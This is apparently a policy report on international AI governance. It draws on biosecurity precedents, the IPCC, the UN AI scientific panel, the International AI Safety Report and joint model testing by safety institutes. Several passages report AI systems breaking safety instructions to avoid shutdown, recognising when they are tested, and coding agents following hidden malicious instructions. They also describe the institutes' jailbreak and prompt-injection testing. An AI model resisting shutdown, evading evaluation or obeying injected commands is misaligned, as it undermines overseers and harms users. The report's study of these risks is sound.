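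Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, gives the convention a major part of the credit for the fact that biological weapons never spread as widely as many people feared. It probably helped restrain governments that had little use for such weapons, but the Soviet case suggests that it did much less to restrain a government that wanted them. An unverified ban on training some class of AI model would have the same weakness.

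### A duty to warn

The International Health Regulations require countries to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about dangerous outbreaks. Governments rewrote them in 2005 after China concealed the early spread of SARS, and they bind 196 countries. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) includes them among its institutional models for AI.

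Officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report. They ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A few diseases, including smallpox, always require notification. WHO can also ask a government about a rumour, and the government then has 24 hours to give a first reply. WHO can declare an international emergency, but it can't enter a country without permission or fine one for failing to report an event.

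COVID-19 tested every part of this system. WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a statement on the city health commission's website. It asked China for information on 1 January, got a reply on 3 January, and declared an emergency on 30 January. An independent panel later found that many governments then did little for most of February. A faster warning would have helped only countries prepared to act on it.

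Reporting an outbreak promptly can also hurt the country that does it. In November 2021 South Africa quickly reported the omicron variant, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. The 2024 amendments to the regulations did little about this incentive to delay reporting. They created a higher alert level called a "pandemic emergency", told each country to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations, and set up a committee to help with implementation. They added no inspections or penalties. Most countries became bound by the amendments in September 2025, but the United States had rejected them that July. In September 2026 governments were still negotiating how to share pathogen samples and the resulting benefits under a separate pandemic agreement, according to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing*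 (2026).

A duty to warn imposes much less on a country than inspections do, so it is the easiest of these arrangements to copy for AI. But the company involved would usually be the first to know of an incident, and it would have the same reason to keep quiet as South Africa had. AI incident reporting could borrow a partial remedy from NIH's draft policy, under which laboratories could report near misses confidentially to a national data centre. NIH would not use the reports for enforcement unless the incident had caused an infection or a release into the environment.

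### DNA orders and mirror life

Laboratories now order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. Before filling an order, a careful supplier compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. If something matches, a specialist reviews the order and may refuse it. Large suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 to do this voluntarily, but screening costs money and competitors can skip it. In an experiment published in 2024, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. A 2024 US framework required federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen, but it did not cover privately funded buyers. An executive order in May 2025 required officials to revise the framework.

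AI has made DNA screening harder. In 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that protein-design software could rewrite toxins so that the screening programs missed many of them. They told the programs' makers before publishing, and patches fixed most of the problem. Screening is still worth having because an attacker who can't get the DNA has to do much more of the work. The same reasoning supports checks on who rents large amounts of computing power, although a dangerous training run is harder to recognise than smallpox DNA.

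Mirror life is the closest recent parallel to 1974. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left- and right-handed forms, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, so immune systems might not recognise it and the viruses that attack bacteria might not be able to infect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards such organisms, warned of the danger in *Science* and said that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence showed they would be safe. They thought making one was at least a decade away. Scientists still disagree about how far the research should go, because some mirror molecules could make useful drugs but the same research could bring a whole organism closer.

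### How far the precedent carries over to AI

Private companies fund most frontier AI, so an AI version of the Guidelines would lack their main means of enforcement, NIH's ability to threaten a university's grants. No public funder has similar leverage over OpenAI or Anthropic. Local committees would also be much weaker, since most members would work for the company seeking approval and would not have NIH's backing. The role that OTA saw for negligence suits would apply better to AI. A court can use a published standard to judge whether a company took reasonable care, even if the company never agreed to it, although a suit normally comes after somebody has been hurt.

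AI companies have already borrowed the idea of containment. Anthropic modelled the "AI Safety Levels" in its 2023 safety policy on the biosafety levels used in laboratories. Containing a model can mean preventing theft of its weights or stopping it from acting outside a test environment. Both are useful, but the analogy is limited because AI companies make money by getting as many people as possible to use their models, whereas biosafety laboratories aim to keep organisms from getting out. AI also has no good equivalent of the weakened bacterium. Developers can filter dangerous biology out of the training data, but if they release the weights, someone else can train some of it back in.

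Experts at Asilomar disagreed about the size of the hazard, so disagreement among AI researchers doesn't by itself rule out a similar approach. But Berg and colleagues listed what biologists needed to find out, such as how long laboratory bacteria survive outdoors, and researchers could answer these questions with experiments. The answers remained useful because laboratories went on using much the same strains. AI developers keep changing their models, so a reassuring result for one model may not hold for its successor. The risk of AI misuse in biology is easier to test, because researchers can compare novices who have a model's help with novices who don't. No comparable trial exists for loss of control, so it's hard to say what evidence should persuade a regulator to relax the rules.

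The 1974 pause held under unusually easy conditions. It covered a few kinds of experiment and lasted about seven months, and the technique had no practical applications yet. A scientist who broke the pause could have gained credit only by publishing the results, which would have revealed the violation. An AI company, by contrast, can train a model in secret and still profit from it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, used an open letter to ask AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and none of the leading developers did.

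Even in biology, restraint put researchers at a competitive disadvantage once the rules differed between countries. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that European advisers left each country free to choose between the American and British guidelines. OTA found that two European groups gained about a year on their American rivals in cloning the hepatitis B virus while the American rules prohibited it. A year's lead would be worth far more to an AI company, so a voluntary pause in AI would probably need monitoring, which the biologists of 1974 managed without.

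## International scientific assessment

International assessment panels read the published research, report where experts agree and disagree, and leave the decisions to governments. At Asilomar, by contrast, the same biologists judged a hazard and wrote the rules for it. The hard part for a panel is getting governments that distrust each other to accept the same account of the facts.

### The IPCC's procedure

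The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. It does no research of its own. Governments first agree on the outline of a report, so they help choose the questions it covers. Governments and accredited organisations nominate authors, and a bureau elected by the governments chooses among the nominees. Authors must declare conflicts of interest.

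The first draft of an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) report goes to other experts for review, and the second goes to both experts and governments. For the 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors dealt with about 78,000 comments. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors attend and can object to wording that their chapters don't support. Delegates accept the chapters without rewriting them.

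In Madrid in 1995, delegates argued at length over one adjective before agreeing that humans had a "discernible" influence on the climate. The main benefit of this approval procedure is that governments have trouble disowning sentences they have approved. The drawback is that they can remove what embarrasses them. In Berlin in 2014, when approving the summary on reducing emissions, they cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the full report kept the analysis.

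The IPCC's extensive review does not prevent every error. Its 2007 assessment said, without a sound basis, that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, although reviewers had queried the passage before publication. The IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after an outside inquiry prompted partly by that error.

An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) by Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. The equivalent body for biodiversity takes about three years. An AI panel that began a seven-year cycle in late 2019 would publish in late 2026, on questions it chose before GPT-3 existed.

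### How the UN appointed its panel

In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN member states promised a scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution sets out the panel's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Members review existing research and publish an annual report, plus "thematic briefs" when they think one is needed. The panel may inform policy but not prescribe it, and it cannot cover military AI.

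More than 2,600 people were candidates for 40 places. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates and Guterres drew up the list, the Inquirer reported. The list has 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions, with no more than two members from any country. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, according to Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus*.

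The United Nations General Assembly voted on the whole list of appointees to the artificial intelligence panel on 12 February 2026 because the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. About 70 countries didn't vote.

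The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, said her country would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection of its members wasn't transparent. The point about authority is weak, because the panel can't regulate anyone. The complaint about selection is fairer, since governments could only accept or reject the list that Guterres gave them. Ukraine abstained, objecting that the expert nominated by Russia had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

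In March the members elected two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, as the resolution requires. They are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

Ties to industry are harder to avoid in AI than in climate science because companies pay for so much of the research. Oweke counts four members of the UN panel whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, September 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties don't show that anyone changed a finding, but the panel's first report lists its 40 authors by country and not by employer, so readers can't tell from it who has an interest in which conclusion.

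### The preliminary report

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its preliminary report in about three months. Members met once in person, in Madrid, and more than 60 times by video. They broadly agreed on the report but did not each have to endorse every point, and no government approved the text. Their account of the process mentions no outside review, and wider consultation with external experts was to follow.

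The haste led to some errors. In the executive summary, the panel says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but in the economics chapter it gives the date as 1940 and limits the claim to the United States. The panel also describes a "1,000% surge" in monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser, from 20 or 30 to 423, which is an increase of at least 1,300%. Neither error affects a conclusion, but outside review would probably have caught both.

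The report covers seven domains.

| Domain | One of the findings |
|---|---|
| AI science and its direction | Methods for evaluating AI agents lag behind what the agents can do |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | Narrow tools help most where local services can act on the results, as in eye screening for over 600,000 people with diabetes risks in India |
| Economy | Forecasts run from under 1% extra productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if AI automates everything |
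| Security, systems and environment | Hidden instructions tricked coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | False claims by AI models persuaded people as well as true ones did |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | Translation software has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak |
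| Management and governance | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but they rarely measure whether they work |

The findings most useful for designing an oversight body show that AI expertise is concentrated in the United States and China, and in private companies. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13, and private companies produced 91% of notable models. Most governments, including many rich ones, lack the staff to assess a frontier model. The panel also found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

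The panel acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether productivity gains on single tasks will produce gains across an economy, or how far AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic. It excludes pandemic risk from military programmes, so governments can't use the panel to assess a state's biological weapons work.

The panel met in Barbados in November 2026, alongside the summit on AI safety. It advises governments but cannot make decisions for them. The day before the summit, it published its second thematic brief, which Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) summarises. A country can use existing AI systems, adapt openly available models or build its own, and the brief advises choosing according to the problem, the resources and national priorities. It identifies data as the most reusable investment and the least funded.

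The brief also claims that countries taking the cheaper routes can "sidestep many AI risks". That is true of the risks from their own use of AI, since a ministry that runs a small crop-forecasting model faces fewer risks than one that hands its work to an autonomous agent. But a cheaper route does not protect them from attacks from abroad, and in July the panel itself had described poorer countries as disproportionately vulnerable to misuse. The claim would have benefited from more scientific scrutiny, which Oweke notes is lighter for briefs than for annual reports.

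### The International AI Safety Report

The other main assessment began outside the UN, when governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned it. Bengio chairs this one too, and the UK AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Montreal. An interim edition, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, came out in 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

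More than 30 people write the International AI Safety Report. Specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated one adviser to the panel. The advisers can give technical feedback, but the writers decide what to do with it. China nominated an adviser and the United States did not, although OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all reviewed the draft.

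In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues dropped subjects such as bias and copyright to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier, where the evidence is thinnest. They separate harms that have already happened from those that remain uncertain, and point out gaps in the evidence even for the first group. For example, criminals clearly use AI for scams and blackmail, but nobody has good figures on how often. Drawing on scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, they consider it plausible that progress will slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. This wide range reflects the uncertainty, but ministers may find it hard to act on.

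To keep up between the two full editions, the team published shorter "Key Updates" in October and November 2025, one mainly about capabilities and the other about safeguards. Updates help, but the report can still miss important developments between publications. In April 2026, two months after the second edition, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company restricted access to it. The UN panel's report in July could cover Mythos, but its figures also dated quickly. It gave 45% as the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions. By November, Anthropic was reporting 74.2% for a model using tools (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

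### Independence and political acceptance

| | IPCC | UN Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissions it | Member governments | UN General Assembly | Governments at the Bletchley summit |
| Outside review | Experts, then experts and governments | None described for the first report | Experts, government nominees, companies and civil society |
| Government approval of the text | Line by line for the summary | No | No |
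| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | One year | About one year |

Governments want assessments that take account of their circumstances, and scientists need to be free to report findings that governments dislike. Oweke argues that a panel with too much government involvement loses its scientific credibility, while one with too little may have no influence on policy. When diplomats negotiated the UN panel, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in its administration and more say in nominations, while rich countries opposed any channel for government influence.

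Diplomats agreed more easily to keep out technology companies and the UN's own agencies, which compete for money and mandates. Oweke writes that member states didn't want the UN's digital office to run the secretariat, but the office now coordinates it. As a partial safeguard, the staff who help with drafting are accountable to the panel on content.

Governments therefore approved the authors but not the text, which lets the panel be blunt. Its July report says that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture", a phrase that would have been hard to get past American and Chinese delegates in a line-by-line review. But no government has committed itself to any of the findings, and the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has rejected the panel outright. The United States might have rejected a less independent panel too, because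 it objected to the UN having any role.

Oweke also points out that the resolution leaves the UN panel's working methods vague because the Assembly couldn't agree on detailed rules, whereas the IPCC's member governments set its rules on conflicts of interest and the preparation of reports. After the February vote, the British delegate asked the panel's members to settle how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedure. That would take little effort. A short round of government comments, with the authors' replies made public, would also let states be heard without giving any of them a veto. The Safety Report's advisory panel already does something close to this.

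### Assessing models without access

AI researchers often need a developer's permission to study a frontier model, whereas climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air without an oil company's permission. The UN panel acknowledges that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that confidence in a model's safety therefore depends largely on developers' goodwill.

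The panel's case study of Mythos relies heavily on Anthropic's own publications for its account of what the model can do. The panel reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Other evidence came from Mozilla, which used the model to find flaws in Firefox. A confirmed flaw is good proof of an ability, whoever announces it, but outsiders can't learn from such announcements how often the model failed or what else it did that the company chose not to publish.

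A panel without special access can compare published tests, examine models whose weights anyone can download, and collect reports of incidents. It can't assess a model that a developer uses internally and hasn't announced. With closed models, it also can't use some of the more promising methods, such as training a detector on a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model is being honest. Having developers review a draft, as the Safety Report does, may remove errors about their products, but they still decide what to disclose.

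The European Union's own panel of experts has more powers than the UN panel. Under the EU's AI Act, it can alert the authorities to a suspected systemic risk and ask the European Commission to demand information from a developer. Its members first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, so it is too early to judge how well this works. The UN panel is unlikely to get similar powers, since states would have to grant them and the United States objects even to a panel that only reviews existing research. It could instead use results from government institutes that test models before release, if those institutes were allowed to publish more of their results.

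### Acting before the evidence is clear

Both AI assessments describe the "evidence dilemma" of acting too early or too late, and climate policy faced a similar one. In 1990 the IPCC's first assessment said that scientists were unlikely to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally for a decade or more. Governments still adopted a climate convention two years later, because basic physics gave them reason to expect warming. But the convention set no binding limits on emissions, so early agreement on the science didn't lead to strong early action.

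AI has no theory that reliably predicts what the next model will be able to do. An assessment can still help by stating the level of confidence in each finding. In IPCC reports, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. The UN panel's first report doesn't grade its findings this way, even though they vary a lot in strength. It cites a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect on employment or wages. The American figure alone would give readers a much firmer impression than the research supports.

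Governments can also decide in advance what they'll do if certain evidence appears. In a foreword to the 2026 Safety Report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw mentions such "if-then" commitments, such as adding protections once a model passes a set threshold for a dangerous ability. This avoids requiring protections against a danger that may never arise, but it depends on tests that can detect the ability in time. Those tests are less reliable now that some models can recognise when they are being tested.

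### Two assessments, one co-chair

The UN panel and the Safety Report divide some of the work. The panel covers languages, children's rights and farming, which the Safety Report leaves out. It also gives governments outside the small group of AI-producing countries a body they helped to appoint. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the report's scope partly to complement the panel's work.

The UN panel and the Safety Report both cover frontier risks, but their agreement on these risks is weaker confirmation than it looks because the two assessments are largely not independent. Besides Bengio, UN panel members Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir worked on the Safety Report, as senior advisers. The panel's preliminary report also cites the Safety Report as its source for the evidence dilemma and for the claim that safety depends on developers' goodwill.

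Neither team has a formal duty to check the other's work. They could exchange drafts before publication and ask people who worked on neither report to compare them. Choosing different chairs would also help, because the teams would be more likely to disagree in public when the evidence allowed it.

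## Joint research and joint testing

Researchers from rival countries have agreed on priorities for AI safety research, and a group of mostly friendly governments has run joint tests of AI models. A shared international laboratory for frontier AI, usually called "CERN for AI", is still only a proposal.

### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They started from a draft that combined the International AI Safety Report with research agendas from companies, governments and academics, and commented on it over several rounds. The result, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), sorts the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.

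A second meeting in May 2026 produced a new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Its contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. The new edition adds a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough. It also gives more weight to tests that still work when a model recognises that it is being tested, and to the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download. It estimates that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

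The Consensus is not independent of the Safety Report, because Bengio helped lead both projects. It commits nobody to spend money. The 2026 edition lists urgent research in seven policy areas, from child safety to loss of control, but does not rank the areas, so it would be little help to a government that could afford only one programme. The document is more useful as evidence that experts at competing American and Chinese companies can accept the same description of the problems.

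It also names "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that competitors can share with little disadvantage to themselves. Boeing and Airbus, for example, compete for orders but collaborate on safety information.

### What rivals can safely share

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries wanted to avoid an accident, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use this case and others to ask what the United States and China could work on together. They consider four dangers of joint research: it might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets about other technology,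 or let a hostile partner plant a backdoor.

| Area | Why rivals might share it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods, such as ways to prove how much compute a training run used | Both sides will trust a tool more if they built it together | Engineers may have to reveal details of their chips, and a partner could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | They mostly write down what everyone already knows | A state may push rules that favour its own companies |
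| Infrastructure, such as a shared computing cluster | Researchers can pool costs and compare results | The same computers can train dangerous models |
| Evaluations of models | Countries can build on each other's results | Some tests require secret knowledge, and some testing techniques also improve the model |

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. Evaluations are harder because testers try to draw out a model's best performance, and the methods they use can also make models more capable. For instance, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers now put that instruction into their products. Verification tools could contain backdoors, but publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws can reduce that risk.

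These judgements rest on reasoning rather than measurement, and Bucknall and colleagues didn't estimate the benefits, so a risky area could still be worth the risk. Sharing is already well under way among academics. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers.

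### The network of government institutes

Governments chose to work together on evaluations, although Bucknall and colleagues rank evaluations among the harder areas for cooperation. The governments made this work easier by mostly partnering with friendly countries and using public test questions and models that anyone could download.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each takes part through the institute or office that handles its government's AI testing. China isn't a member. In its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), the network hoped to start "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety".

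In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government, which took over as coordinator, described the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The new name probably also made membership easier for the United States, which had removed "safety" from the name of its own institute, now CAISI, six months earlier. The United States had helped lead the first joint test, contributed to the second and taken no part in the third, but it was still a member in July 2026.

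### Three joint tests

In autumn 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same school maths problems. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the American one, even though both teams gave it the same eight worked examples. The teams compared their code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the answers and in how much text the model could write. After the correction, the score in Singapore's test was 96.2%, according to *A Pilot Testing Exercise* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

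On a reading test, the American team wrote detailed instructions and asked the model to reason before answering, and it scored 82.7 out of 100. The British team gave it basic instructions, and it scored 73.3. Neither team made a mistake, so debugging could not close the gap. If a law or treaty set a threshold of 80, the same model would score above it in the United States and below it in Britain. Any such threshold therefore needs to specify how hard testers should try to get a high score.

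The next exercise, in early 2025, tested whether protections that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to trick a model into bypassing its protections. Another AI model graded the answers, and then speakers of each language did too. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human graders found 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Protections were usually a little weaker outside English, especially against jailbreaks.

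The AI grader's ratings differed from the humans' on 19% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Most often, the AI grader had accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. Translation also caused problems. Canadian graders working on the Cantonese prompts found that one prompt, about infringing T. S. Eliot's copyright, no longer described an offence because his copyright had expired in Canada.

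By July 2025 the network had moved on to testing AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. For each of nine languages, the institutes prepared 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Some asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests that led the agent to a file with a hidden malicious instruction. The tools were simulated, so no real money could move. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives average pass rates of about 46% for a large closed model and 23% for a smaller open one.

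Those rates make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent request or using a tool incorrectly. In English, agents failed about 30% of the innocent tasks for these reasons. The AI graders were also less reliable than in the previous exercise, disagreeing with humans on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language.

A separate part of the exercise tested two open-weight models on hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. On about half of the 79 puzzles in one set, the models succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so a tester who tried once could easily have concluded that a model lacked an ability it had. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference, which is encouraging for comparing results across countries, but this finding may not hold for newer and more capable models.

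### Who does the testing

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the test of agents, but Singapore ran them. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises, so national income doesn't fully explain the division of work. The AI graders did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, whose speakers had little control over the grading system. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of a test. That would cost more and take longer, but a country that has only translated questions can't repeat a test if it doubts the result.

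None of these exercises was a check on a model before release, and the network warned in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) against reading the results as a sign that a model was safe. The American and British institutes have come closer to oversight by working as a pair. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, they tested o1 together during a limited period of access before its release in December 2024. They needed OpenAI's consent to get that access.

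Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after the one on agents. In July 2026 the network instead completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, described in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers choosing a test, recording the settings, getting the best performance out of a model, and keeping logs. It addresses the problems that the American, British and Singaporean teams ran into in 2024.

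### How CERN works

European governments founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 to rebuild their science after the war. By 2025 it had 25 member states, all European except Israel. Each country sends two delegates to the governing council, one for the government and one for its scientists, but has a single vote. Most questions need only a simple majority, according to an essay by the British think tank Chatham House on copying the model for AI. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, so Germany pays about a fifth of the total, though its vote counts the same as Estonia's.

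CERN's members jointly pay for machines that none of them would build alone. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers from hundreds of universities and laboratories helped design and build the Large Hadron Collider, which physicists used to find the Higgs boson in 2012. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or otherwise make them available. Politics still affects the laboratory, whose council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

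CERN had two advantages that an AI laboratory would lack. No company was building a better collider, and the Higgs boson had no commercial or military use.

The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has found 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects labelled "CERN for AI". Most are for a public computing centre, a safety laboratory, or a single secure site for the most advanced development, and these would have very different effects.

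### A public computing centre

University researchers can't afford the chips that large companies use, so some proposals would have governments buy them jointly. The computer scientist Holger Hoos imagines a research centre that would be a "beacon" and attract talent from all over the world. Supporters also expect the centre to produce things that companies have little reason to pay for, such as auditing tools and datasets for detecting bias. Researchers who wanted to work on large models would no longer have to join a technology company.

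Such a centre would cost far more than CERN, whose members contribute a little over a billion Swiss francs a year. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that supports the idea, estimates a cost of €30–35 billion for the first three years. That would still be small compared with private spending, since the 2026 Singapore Consensus projects that the year's investment in AI will exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy. AI chips also go out of date within a few years, whereas the Large Hadron Collider has been running since 2008. But Chatham House points out that chips and servers come in standard units, so governments could expand an AI centre much faster than a collider.

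The centre might also speed up the AI race. If it trained large models to catch up with the leading companies, it would be one more competitor, but without such models it might struggle to recruit the people it was meant to attract. A centre that served medicine or climate science would avoid much of this problem but contribute less to frontier safety.

Europe has gone furthest with this version. In February 2025 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and compared the plan to CERN. By October 2025 the EU had also chosen 19 smaller "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups access to supercomputers. In November 2025 the Commission launched a €107 million pilot of RAISE, a virtual institute that pools computing power, data and money for scientists who use AI. These projects are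 networks of separate sites, some partly private, meant mainly to help Europe compete and do better science. They could help with safety testing if the Commission reserved computing time for it.

### A safety laboratory

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and others want an international laboratory that would focus on making AI safe, on a larger scale than any one company or country could manage. It could compare models from competing developers, who are unlikely to let each other study their models in any depth. A treaty could give the laboratory legal protections and direct government funding, so it would face less political pressure than a national institute.

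Like the scientific panels, such a laboratory would depend on companies for access to the best models. Some research might require a copy of a model, which would give thieves another place to steal it from. Companies would have little reason to agree, since the laboratory might publish findings that embarrass them and help their rivals. Several developers have promised access to selected researchers, but Chatham House doubts that these promises will mean much without regulation. One alternative is a legal duty to share information, like the one aviation safety law places on companies.

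The laboratory could still use open-weight models to study how models work internally or why protections fail. This would work well for research into methods, but it would do little to show whether a model about to be released is dangerous.

CERN's openness would also need limits in AI research, because a full account of how to defeat a model's protections would help attackers. In one of the essays that UK AISI lists, Canada's institute suggests a workable rule: evaluators should be open about their purpose and methods but withhold details such as test questions about biological weapons.

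### A single secure site

Ian Hogarth, who later chaired the UK's institute, proposed in 2023 that governments confine the most advanced AI research to a highly secure facility he called "the Island". The same year, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only organisation allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would share the benefits and ban such work everywhere else. Companies could still build narrower systems.

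Only this version of the three tries to end the race directly. Developers with no competitors could take as long as they needed over safety, and guards would have one site to protect instead of many. But a thief or spy would also know exactly where to go, and if the site's scientists chose a flawed approach, no rival laboratory would expose the flaw. The research would also have to be largely secret, unlike CERN's, which is open.

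Whoever controlled the site would also have extraordinary power. Supporters can answer that a few companies already have much of this power and that a council of governments would at least be accountable to more people, but that accountability would depend on the voting rules. The United States and China are unlikely to accept one vote per country because they would be giving up the most, and rules that favoured them would give other countries little reason to join. The Baruch Plan ran into the same problem with the Soviet Union.

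Physicists joined CERN because they would otherwise have had no large accelerator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have their own computers, staff and customers, so they would hand over their most valuable work only if the law forced them to. Even talk of a ban might make them rush to finish as much as possible before it took effect. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis say they don't address whether such a ban is politically feasible.

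## Ethical guidelines

In 2021 the members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted common principles for how people should build and use AI. The members included China, Russia and most of Europe. These governments would never merge their AI laboratories, but agreeing on principles was easier because the principles aren't binding.

### Human oversight as a guideline, a standard and a law

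Ethical guidelines list values, such as fairness or privacy, and name who should uphold them, but they usually don't specify how. Under the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), for example, those who build or operate AI should put safeguards in place, "such as capacity for human agency and oversight". They should also be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm. How much oversight is enough depends on the context and the state of the art. A company could assign a large team or a single employee to monitoring, and it would be hard to prove that either was inadequate.

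A technical standard turns an ethical value into a requirement that an auditor can check. For hospital software that ranks patients by urgency, a standard might require that a nurse can reverse any ranking in one step and that the software logs each reversal. But a hospital could meet this standard even if its nurses approved every ranking without reviewing it.

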